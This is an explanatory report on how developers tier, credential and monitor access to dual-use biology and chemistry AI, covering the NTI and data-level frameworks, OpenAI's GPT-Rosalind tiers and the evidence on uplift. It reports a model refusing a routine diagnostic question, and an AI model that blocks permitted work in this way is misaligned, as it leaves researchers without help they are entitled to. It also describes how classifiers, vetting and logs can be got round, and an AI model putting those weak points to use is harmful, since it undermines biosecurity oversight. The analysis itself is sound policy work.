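# Restricting and monitoring access to sensitive scientific AI: tiers, credentials, query logs and how well they work

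## What is being restricted, and what the restrictions are for

Several kinds of artificial intelligence now help scientists with biology and chemistry, and some of that help would also be useful to someone trying to make a weapon. The companies and laboratories behind the most capable systems therefore limit who may use them and for what. They ask applicants who they are, sort them into access tiers (levels of permitted use, each with its own conditions and oversight), screen questions and answers in real time, keep records, and sometimes close an account or call the authorities. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported that the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons.

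### The systems and the data

The most familiar systems are general language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They advise on laboratory work in ordinary prose. For example, a biologist can give one the raw results of an experiment and ask what they mean. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* presents a test of 100 such routine tasks.

A biological AI tool learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences and predicts or designs sequences. ESM3, for example, generated a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. In chemistry, a system called Coscientist used the language model GPT-4 to plan reactions and carry them out on automated equipment. Both examples come from a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

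Proposed restrictions also cover datasets. Laboratories have measured how mutations in the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus affect its ability to evade the immune system, and such measurements help predict which variants will spread. Similar data could also be used to train a model to design a more dangerous virus. Writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, Yassif argued for tiered access to the large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years. She did not propose withdrawing data that is already public, because she thought that would be futile and would harm public health work.

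The distinction between chatbots and biological tools is already becoming less clear. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company's general models can now design new proteins using reasoning and ordinary code, without calling a specialised model to generate the designs.

All of this is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, pointed out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information behind a bioweapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine. Chan and colleagues recount an early example from chemistry, in which researchers took a model built for drug discovery and within hours had it list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. A developer cannot simply remove the harmful uses from such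 a system. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse biological requests, describes developers as choosing between refusing broad categories of biology, which hinders science, and a more permissive policy, which may allow models to give dangerous help.

### Why the control has to sit outside the model

A chatbot receives requests in sentences, so its developer can train it to recognise and decline hazardous ones. A protein model receives a string of letters that stand for amino acids and returns another string or a score. A vaccine designer and a poisoner could enter the same string, so the input doesn't reveal the user's purpose. Chan and colleagues explain that refusal training requires a model that represents intent and can decline a request, and models of protein and DNA do neither. Developers can withhold hazardous data from training, though this has limits, which a later section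 covers. Any other control has to act on who can use the model and on what it outputs.

The chatbot's advantage is also smaller than it looks. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that refusals respond to the wording of a request and take little account of the user's intent. They can also appear or disappear between versions of the same model. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, examined OpenAI's flagship model before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that ran without its safety classifiers (separate models that read queries or outputs and flag or block the dangerous ones). That variant rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The variants with full production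 safeguards refused throughout, so those safeguards worked even when the model's own refusals were missing.

Safeguards outside the model depend on control over where it runs. With hosted access, the model runs on its owner's servers, where the owner can check users, record queries and cut people off. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run them without the developer's oversight. Chan and colleagues conclude that monitoring, revocation and output screening cannot be enforced once the weights are released.

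Many biological AI tools are already openly available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. The study assessed only 57 tools in detail, so these percentages represent about thirteen tools with high misuse potential, eight of them fully open source. A larger survey in the same report found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

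*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes a small test. A molecular biologist asked how a soap-like compound removes human cells from clinical samples before sequencing, a routine diagnostic question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but four open-weight models answered, one of them for five cents. The blogger reached those four through a commercial hosting service. Hosting a model makes access controls possible, but the host still has to apply them, and a user who meets a control on an open-weight model can use the same model elsewhere.

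When nobody hosts the model, checks have to happen elsewhere. A company that makes DNA to order can check the sequence and the customer, and a data custodian can vet whoever asks for a dataset. Every control in the following sections relies on a model host, a DNA supplier or a data custodian.

### Four effects, and what would show each

A control can block misuse, deter it, detect it in time for someone to act, or supply evidence afterwards. Each function requires a different kind of proof that the control works. A query log, which records what a user asked and what the system returned, does not block misuse by itself, but it may be the only evidence an investigator has.

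Blocking is the easiest to test. Testers send requests they know to be harmful, with the control switched on and then off, and count what gets through. SecureBio's comparison of variants works this way. This method measures blocked queries, but a person whose query is blocked may still get help elsewhere. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which a user affiliated with a military research institute wanted help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Claude refused, and the user tried less restricted models. This is displacement, in which misuse moves to another tool or account. A provider that counts only its own refusals will record it as a success.

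Deterrence means that a person does not attempt misuse because they expect to be stopped or caught. It is the hardest effect to establish because it leaves no trace in any log. The evidence would have to show that people who know about the monitoring attempt misuse less often than similar people who do not, with no matching rise elsewhere. A provider could gather some of this evidence by showing a warning notice to a random half of its users.

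Evidence that misuse was detected in time should include dates showing that someone noticed the activity and acted on it before the user had what they needed. A list of caught cases is also of little use without the number missed. Nobody can know that number for real misuse, but planted test accounts would give an estimate.

Providing evidence after an incident requires an audit trail, a log complete and protected enough for an outsider to reconstruct who did what, and when. An investigator could show that a log meets this standard by reconstructing events from it in a real case or an exercise. Such evidence is needed. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense finds that investigators are still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

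No AI-assisted biological attack is known to have happened, but that doesn't demonstrate any of the four effects. Successful biological attacks were exceedingly rare long before chatbots, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* stresses, because few people want to commit one and fewer still have the skill. For illustration, suppose there would be one attack every twenty years on average without controls. The chance of three years without an attack would then be 86% without controls and 93% with controls that halved the rate. Three years without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the controls worked. The absence of known AI-assisted attacks could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the models were not yet much help.

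### One query from application to action

A hospital microbiologist, for example, might want a restricted model to answer the question about clinical samples that Opus 5.5 refused.

Trusted access is the usual name for a programme that gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted system than the public gets. The provider checks each applicant's identity, employer and purpose, and may reject the application. If it accepts the applicant, it places them in a tier. Members of the public get the most restricted tier without vetting. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access among the safeguards on its life-sciences model.

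When the microbiologist types her question, a classifier checks it, and perhaps the draft answer too, and lets it pass, blocks it or raises a flag, which is a signal that a query or account needs attention. The classifier's strictness may depend on her tier. The provider logs the exchange. If there was a flag, a reviewer looks at it, ideally together with the rest of the account's history, since context can make an odd question look reasonable or an ordinary one look odd. The provider should then take no action against the microbiologist, or should apologize to her. In the cases Leong describes, Anthropic banned accounts, confined suspicious ones to older and less capable models, and shared its findings with government authorities.

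A weakness in an early control undermines the later ones. Banning an account achieves little if the provider never knew who held it, and query logs can't help catch anyone if nobody examines them. *BioFirewall* reports that an NTI framework treats managed access as the foundation for the other guardrails, presumably for this reason.

### How large the underlying risk is

How much harm these restrictions can prevent depends on how much the models help people cause it, and experts disagree about that. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning what a person can do with a model beyond what they could do without it.

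By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026), but nobody knew how much that would help someone doing laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. All had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025, with safety classifiers off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. A later pooled analysis estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which is compatible with both no help and substantial help. People with models did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate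 steps.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that wrong advice from models contributed to the result, which many readers had taken as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 participants with models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 succeeded. But only 29 had used the right materials with the right method, often because a model had advised them wrongly, so the success rate at the bench was perhaps 41%, not 21%. They add that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and they expect greater uplift in future trials. That is reasonable, but confirming it would require repeating the trial with current models.

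Language models already make novices much more accurate on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, though the study had only 57 participants.

The evidence is thinner for experts, and most of it comes from developers. In a disclosure quoted by Hindustan Times, Anthropic says its Fable 5 model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI places GPT-6.2 Astra at its "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. OpenAI also asked two leading experts in pandemic science to get new threat ideas from the same model with its safeguards removed. However, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026)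 quotes their verdict that the model struggled to produce creative or novel ideas.

Sceptics such as Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, argue that seven steps with an even chance each give less than a 1% chance of completing the chain, so help with a few of them changes little. The arithmetic is right, but it also shows that help with every step could matter a great deal. Raising each step to 70% makes the chance of finishing about 8%, ten times higher. The calculation also assumes one try per step, while a patient person can try again. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the premise in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills.

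The disagreement affects which controls are worth having. If bad advice was holding novices back, each better chatbot removes some of that barrier, so restricting chatbots matters more with every release. If the main obstacle is hands-on lab skill, restricting chatbots helps less, and controlling access to DNA and materials helps more. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, judged the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk to be relatively limited, but expected that to change as models built specifically for biology develop, according to a summary of a New York Times analysis by the Greek outlet enikos.gr. Those specialised models cannot refuse requests, and many are already free to download.

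## How systems, data and users are sorted into access tiers

A provider that wants to give some people more access than others can offer them different models, apply different safeguards to the same model, or restrict data that could be used to build one. Many programmes combine these methods, each of which leaves something uncontrolled.

### Tiering models, safeguards and data

OpenAI's life-sciences system, GPT-Rosalind, started as a separate model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the June version as GPT-5.5 with further training, comparable to GPT-5.5 outside biology and available only to trusted organisations. A developer can also restrict access to the larger of two models. Carter and Butchello note in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that EvolutionaryScale, which developed ESM3, offers the full model on its own servers and openly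 releases a smaller version to academic researchers.

Tiering the model protects well as long as the public version is weaker, because someone who gets past its safeguards gains only what the weaker model can do. That gap may not last. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, has the same weights as its general flagship, GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training in biology. It still beat the specially trained version 5.5 on all three of OpenAI's life-sciences tests, including medicinal chemistry, where it scored 49.6% against 28.9%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). These are OpenAI's own results, at the highest reasoning budget it tried. If they hold, a general model overtook the restricted specialist model within five months.

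OpenAI gives approved customers of GPT-Rosalind-6 the same weights as the public but looser safeguards, so the model answers more of their questions. On a test of biological risk knowledge, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of questions and GPT-6 Astra, the public version, refused 29.2%. With refusals counted as wrong answers, they scored 78.3% and 63.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions answered gives about 86% and 89%. This correction is rough, because the scores use the most common of 32 answers and the refusal rates may not, but it suggests that refusals explain the whole gap.

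A provider can tighten or loosen safeguards without training a new model, and can move a customer between tiers quickly. But the model in every tier, including the public one, has the dangerous capability, so nothing in the model itself limits the damage if the safeguards fail or an outsider takes over an approved account.

OpenAI's cyber security programme responds differently to the same request depending on the user's access tier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*, the public model refuses to write working code to exploit a known software flaw. The middle tier, for defensive work, supplies the code with documentation, and the top tier, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also runs the attack on a test server. OpenAI stressed that GPT-5.5-Cyber is less restricted than the standard version but no more capable, and that it still blocks attacks on third parties.

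Data controls act earlier than either of these, because they can keep a model from acquiring a capability at all, and they are the only one of the three that can affect open-weight models. Early evidence consistently suggests that they could work. The developers of ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, and the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that both models then did poorly on tasks about the missing viruses. But Evo 2 got better at predicting human viruses after some of the paper's authors trained it on them, so one developer's decision to leave data out achieves little if other developers can still get that data.

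Some access tiers for data already exist. GISAID, a database of pathogen genomes, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit, set up tiered access to material from a study of weaknesses in DNA-order screening, because publishing all of it could have helped people evade that screening.

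### NTI's four risk levels

In January 2026, NTI published a framework by Carter and Butchello that sorts biological AI tools first by how dangerous they are and then by how much of the tool a user receives. To develop it, they held six interviews with developers and funders who had tried or considered restricting access, then interviewed 15 people about a draft and ran a workshop. Carter and Butchello present the levels, which rest on this expert judgement, as a starting point.

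| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version | Passing the model on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Everyone | Everyone | Open-source licence |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone | Only to other identifiable, legitimate users |
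| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity; unlikely to work for other viruses | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users | Prohibited |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on variants | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Prohibited |

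From level 2 up, hosting lowers the entry requirement by one step, because a host can still oversee how people use the tool. Carter and Butchello also expect hosting to widen access, since a scientist who cannot install a protein model may be able to use one through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send queries to a model on its owner's servers.

A developer can release a model's code, training data and weights separately. Releasing only the code lets other scientists judge the method. Releasing both the code and the data is riskier, because anyone with enough computing power can then train an equivalent model. In that case, withholding the weights protects the model only while training is too expensive for most people.

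The framework is much less specific about oversight than about admission. Carter and Butchello suggest counting each user's queries, rechecking heavy users, and screening inputs. For example, asking a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen might raise a flag. But they don't say which measures apply at which level, and they acknowledge that many are underdeveloped. Two developers could both follow the framework for a level 4 tool while one reviewed every flagged query and the other only counted queries. This is a substantial gap because the framework relies on that oversight to justify looser admission.

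Someone also has to run the tiers for years. Most laboratories can manage registration by email, but the checks at levels 3 and 4 need staff, and an academic group with high turnover may not keep them up. Carter and Butchello therefore favour shared platforms. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform with broad, equitable access to its biological AI tools. Carter and Butchello think other funders could follow, because a funder can use its existing relationships with the groups it supports to check who a user is and why they need a tool.

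### Biosecurity Data Levels

One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees called biological AI tools a condensed form of their training data. Bloomfield and colleagues start from the same idea and rank data in five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could be expected to learn from it. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two sets of numbers don't correspond.

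| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access control | Examples of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None; monitoring optional | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Access logs, limits on download volume, detection of unusual behaviour |
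| BDL-2 | Host range, crossover between species, environmental stability and evasion of diagnostics, for virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | As above, plus hardware keys and watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatments, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use | As above, plus a trusted research environment and decoy data |
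| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion compared with known natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | As above, with more identity checks and full tracking of the data's history |

The rules would apply only to data that laboratories have yet to produce, and Yassif's proposal has the same limit. Bloomfield and colleagues want to set the controls before a dataset is generally available to AI developers, because copies of public data may be anywhere. They also point out that computing power and code are now widely accessible, while biological data still takes money and expertise to produce.

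Because the restrictions cover only new data, they lose the most force at BDL-1, the lowest restricted level. Public databases already hold many viral sequences, so restricting new ones would change little. Measurements of what particular mutations do are scarcer, and Carter and Butchello describe data as a key bottleneck for tools that deal with pathogens. Restricting new measurements at BDL-3 and BDL-4 could therefore make a real difference, at least until someone publishes a comparable dataset elsewhere.

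For those two levels, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments, which are secure computing spaces for approved users. Instead of downloading the data, scientists send code to run on isolated machines that hold the data and accept no incoming internet connections. The environment records the work, and a reviewer checks each result before it leaves. Reviewers of health data look for details that identify patients, and here they would also look for dangerous sequences and usable laboratory instructions. Bloomfield and colleagues would bar users from taking out the raw weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights can carry much of what the model learned from that data.

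OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already let researchers analyse sensitive medical records in such environments. The paper acknowledges that neither involves training large AI models, which needs far more computing power. One of the safeguards proposed for BDL-3, hiding data even from the system's administrators while research goes on, is still an unsolved problem. And if a model can't leave the trusted research environment, the people who trained it have to use it there, so the environment would have to host models for years as well as store data.

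The levels also assume that a model needs measurements of a property to predict it, but Bloomfield and colleagues note that several models use only sequences to predict how well a virus will replicate and spread. If larger models generalise further from sequences, ordinary BDL-1 data could give them capabilities that the scheme places at BDL-3, and the levels would need revision.

### The tiers companies run

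OpenAI has the most elaborate set of biology tiers, and built most of it in 2026. It opened GPT-Rosalind to qualified enterprise customers in the United States on 16 April, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* added a route for vetted developers and US government partners on 29 May. By early June, eligible organisations worldwide could join the preview, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The preview ended on 11 September. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* added a route for university laboratories on 15 October.

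A separate programme gives vetted organisations access to OpenAI's general models for use in biology. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists approved uses, including vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching, but does not specify which normally refused questions the models will answer for these users.

OpenAI sorts approved GPT-Rosalind customers into two further tiers, Discovery and Research, according to its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday scientific work and has stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier biology and requires a further review. The table compares these tiers with Carter and Butchello's account of the terms for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures.

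| Tier | Who qualifies | What it unlocks | What stays closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI default models | The public | General models with standard safeguards | Many sensitive questions; GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% in the test above |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations whose mission fits the research | General models for approved biology work | GPT-Rosalind |
| Rosalind Discovery | Approved organisations | Version 5.5 for reading literature, analysing data and planning experiments | The Research versions; use in products for outsiders |
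| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass further review | GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research | Help with making biological weapons; use in products for outsiders |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted developers and US government partners | GPT-Rosalind for biodefence, public health and pandemic preparedness | For government bodies, any other use |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Verified laboratories at US universities | GPT-Rosalind and the standard business models | API access |
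| AlphaFold 3, hosted | Anyone | A version of the model on Google's servers | The weights |
| AlphaFold 3, download | Users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation | The weights | No technical limit after download |

The Academic Plan includes up to 30 free seats for up to a year, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026), a Russian report on the launch.

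A higher or newer tier can be less permissive. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the risk questions, compared with 1.8% for version 5.5. Research customers who object to the new refusals can keep using version 5.5, which is less capable. In September OpenAI announced that all eligible organisations would get the latest Rosalind models as they came out, but Discovery customers don't receive the GPT-6 version. The two statements are consistent only if eligibility now depends on the tier.

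OpenAI leaves part of the control to its customers. According to Infobae, customers must limit the model to authorised users and have a qualified person review its output before it informs an experiment, a publication or an important decision. OpenAI can check at admission that a customer has such a rule, but it is much harder to tell from a query log whether anyone in the laboratory follows it.

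Google DeepMind's tiers for AlphaFold 3 control how much of the model a user gets. The company also plans to offer trusted access to its Gemini models and specialised science models through work with the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, but it has not yet published tiers for that access.

Anthropic's best-documented access tier is in cyber security. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber, Anthropic was limiting its Mythos model to about 40 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI, by contrast, was offering a broader group one model with several levels of restriction. Anthropic also uses its kind of tiering to reduce access, by confining suspicious accounts to weaker models.

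### A vaccine laboratory under each scheme

Suppose a laboratory that makes a vaccine against a respiratory virus wants to know which mutations would let the virus escape the antibodies the vaccine produces. It needs a specialised model to predict these mutations, measurements to train or test that model, and a general language model to help interpret the results.

Under the NTI framework, the specialised model closely resembles the level 4 example. The laboratory could use a hosted version if it identified itself and gave a credible reason. To download the weights, it would have to document a specific project. If the laboratory chose a general protein model with no laboratory validation, level 2 would apply, and the laboratory could use the hosted version without checks.

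The data rules depend on when the measurements were made and what they show. Published measurements would remain unrestricted. New ones would fall under BDL-3 because they concern immune evasion in a virus that infects people. If the virus came from a family with pandemic potential and the laboratory found variants that escaped antibodies better than known strains, the results would belong in BDL-4. Vaccine designers look for those variants, so the results of a successful experiment would face the strictest controls. The one exception Bloomfield and colleagues make is that policymakers should lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

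At OpenAI, the laboratory could start with a default model, which might refuse the request. Trusted Access for Biology Research expressly covers vaccine development. Discovery might be enough, since it covers data analysis and experiment planning, but predicting immune escape could also count as frontier work, which requires Research approval. OpenAI decides which tier applies. Access to AlphaFold 3 depends on the laboratory's affiliation. A university group can download the weights, while a vaccine company has to use the hosted version.

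The same laboratory gets quite different treatment under different schemes, partly because they rank different things. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI's) levels start with the tool, the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) start with the data, and OpenAI's tiers depend mainly on the organisation. Measurements of how proteins from a pandemic virus bind to human receptors fall under BDL-4, yet Carter and Butchello place a general predictor of protein interactions at level 1 of NTI's scheme.

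Their rules for the most dangerous models also conflict. The NTI framework would let a verified user with a specific project have the full level 4 model, under a licence that forbids sharing it. The framework makes a protected space that prevents downloading optional. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data inside the research environment. This is safer than NTI's rule, since a licence can't recover a copied file, but NTI's rule makes it easier for other scientists to reproduce and improve the work.

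Google DeepMind gives its fullest access to academics, while OpenAI admitted companies first and opened a dedicated academic route six months later. Neither choice is much of a guide to who is more likely to misuse a model. Carter and Butchello observe that commercial considerations often shape such decisions alongside security. AlphaFold 3 is an example, because access to it is restricted even though its closest match in their framework is a level 1 tool that everyone could download.

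### Ranking a tool before anyone has tested it

All of these schemes require someone to judge danger in advance, and those judgements are least reliable for new tools. Carter and Butchello say a proper assessment requires knowledge of how people develop biological weapons, where they get stuck and what else they could use. Few developers have that expertise. Carter and Butchello adapt a list of misuse scenarios from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe. They also name three factors that should raise a tool's level: training on newly generated experimental data, the ability to produce novel designs, and the ability to generalise across organisms. They concede that there is no best practice yet for assigning levels.

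A reviewer could reasonably place Evo 2 at level 2 or level 3. The model was trained on a large and diverse collection of genomes and generalises widely, so before laboratory validation it would have matched the level 2 example. Hindustan Times reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute then used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes, and that 16 of the designs became working viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. Under NTI's factors, novel designs that work in the laboratory should raise the model by a level. But these viruses infect bacteria, and Evo 2 did poorly on viruses that infect humans, which are reasons to keep it at level 2.

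The choice would now have little practical effect on Evo 2 itself. The framework would restrict downloads to identified users even at level 2, but the model's weights are already public. The case also shows a flaw in using validation as a criterion. A model gets a lower rank when nobody has tested its designs, although testing does not change the model. The framework therefore comes close to treating a missing test as evidence of safety, when it should be treated as uncertainty.

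A scheme that sorts tools by category would restrict a specialised protein designer but overlook a chatbot that could do much of the same work. NTI's levels apply only to biological AI tools, so they leave out ordinary chatbots, yet OpenAI's general models now design proteins too. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets. Specialised models helped select the candidates, however, and OpenAI acknowledges that predicting a complete protein structure remained a clear weakness.

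Large companies test their models before release, which helps, but the result depends on how they score the test. OpenAI treats 80% on the biological risk test as an indication of "High" capability, the level below its maximum. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% when refusals counted as misses and 85.0% when they counted as correct answers. OpenAI uses the higher figure because safety training may hide some of the model's capabilities. That is the right choice for deciding how much protection a model needs, because a user who gets past the refusals will get the information they withheld. However, a developer who wanted a lower rating could report the lower score without stating anything false.

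The data levels have the same problem even earlier, because Bloomfield and colleagues want the lead scientist to classify a dataset before collecting it. They criticise existing US policy on dual-use research for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague for consistent decisions, but their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They plan to replace it with precise rules about virus families, types of measurement and quantities of data, which would make decisions more consistent. Testing whether the rules also captured the right data would require experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure what the resulting models can do. They call for such experiments, and the results for ESM3 and Evo 2 are a start.

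Until more of that work exists, the consequences of assigning a tool the wrong level are a better guide than the levels alone. If a developer assigns a hosted tool too high a level, legitimate users lose time, but the developer can relax the rules later. If it assigns too low a level and publishes the weights, it can't take them back. This favours hosting a powerful new biological tool first and releasing the weights only after testing. That approach places a heavy burden on academic developers, who may have no budget for servers or staff to vet users, and who often need to share their models openly to publish. Carter and Butchello therefore ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who restrict access appropriately.

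## How applicants are verified, and how well verification holds up

Every tier above the public one depends on credentialing, which means establishing who an applicant is, where they work and whether their purpose is legitimate. The provider also needs to know whether the applicant's institution can supervise them and whether all of this stays true after approval. Evidence on one of these points rarely settles another. A well-published virologist can easily prove her name and employer, but the provider still won't know what she will do with the model.

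| Question | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person real? | Phone or email check, identity document, video call | What the person intends |
| Do they belong to the institution? | Institutional email address, publications, a colleague's word | Their current role, and whether the institution knows about the application |
| Can the institution supervise them? | Biosafety committee, written security policies, public website | Whether anyone follows the policies, and whether the institution is a front |
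| Is the purpose legitimate? | Project description, grant documents | Whether the user will keep to the project |
| Does this stay true? | Duty to report changes, periodic reviews | Changes that nobody reports |

### The criteria NTI proposes

Carter and Butchello's framework for NTI matches the checks to the risk level, starting at level 2. Before giving an applicant a full tool at that level, the developer runs an automated check of their email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in such tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation is enough. If the developer doesn't know the institution, it looks for a website or other public information.

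At level 3, the developer confirms the person's identity by phone, video call or government document. It also uses publications, conference appearances or a profile on ORCID, a registry of researchers, to check that the applicant takes part in science. If the applicant works for a company, the developer can check that the company's mission fits. Carter and Butchello would add a training course on preventing misuse, if a suitable one exists. Level 4 also requires a specific project. The developer looks at grant documents, asks whether the institution supports or oversees the work, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

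An institutional email address shows that someone controls an account at the institution, but a professor and a summer student may have the same kind of address. Publications show that a scientist of that name exists, but the developer still has to establish that the applicant is that scientist. A colleague's confirmation is the strongest check on the list because it brings in a second person, but it adds much less if the applicant supplies the contact than if the developer finds the colleague independently.

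The weakest item is the "reasonable explanation", which Carter and Butchello accept at levels 2 and 3 when other evidence is missing. They have good reason to include it, because measures of legitimacy favour people at established, well-funded institutions, and several of their interviewees wanted flexibility for researchers elsewhere, particularly in the Global South. But a front company can look much like a new institute with a thin public record on paper. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to assess the evidence. That would help honest applicants with unusual careers, but it would also make the outcome depend on how persuasive an applicant is.

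When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin sequence, companies that make DNA to order often ask for documents proving that the customer's institution is legitimate and for signed approval from its biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello's checks do not go that far, even at level 4. They reason that an AI tool supplies only information, while a DNA company supplies physical material.

That is a fair argument when the user must still order DNA, because the supplier then makes a second check. But two checks protect much better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a false applicant has a 10% chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing both is 1%. If the same false institution satisfies both companies, the chance could be close to 10%. An AI provider therefore gains little by copying a DNA supplier's checks and more by examining different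 evidence.

Some organisations do very little formal checking. One case study in the NTI report covers a small foundation that shares datasets for training biological AI tools. Its partners ask for access by email and receive a username, a password and a key. The foundation has mostly worked with people it already knows, so it hasn't needed anything more formal. Personal acquaintance is good evidence of identity and affiliation, probably better than most documents, but a provider with thousands of applicants can't rely on it. The foundation also controlled access mainly to protect the contributors' right to publish first.

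### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask

OpenAI asks organisations applying for Trusted Access for Biology Research to provide a verifiable identity and affiliation, and to show that the person applying is authorised to do so on the organisation's behalf. Requiring this authorisation makes it harder for one employee to enrol a whole laboratory without its management knowing. The research purpose must also fit the institution's mission, and OpenAI may ask for more documents before approval or at any time afterwards.

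In the rest of the agreement, the customer confirms that it has channels for reporting misconduct and basic controls against insider threats, such as background checks where appropriate and periodic reviews of who has access. It must also name someone to oversee the programme and watch for these threats. The customer must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, and must report any material change to its application. A false answer counts as a breach of contract. Except for some government bodies, customers also agree to cover certain costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms.

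These promises are worth more from some applicants than from others. A pharmaceutical company has money and a reputation to lose, so it has a strong reason to answer truthfully and supervise its staff. A front company has neither, and someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract. For protection against such applicants, OpenAI has to rely on its own checks. The signed promises still help because they name a responsible person and give OpenAI clear grounds for ending access.

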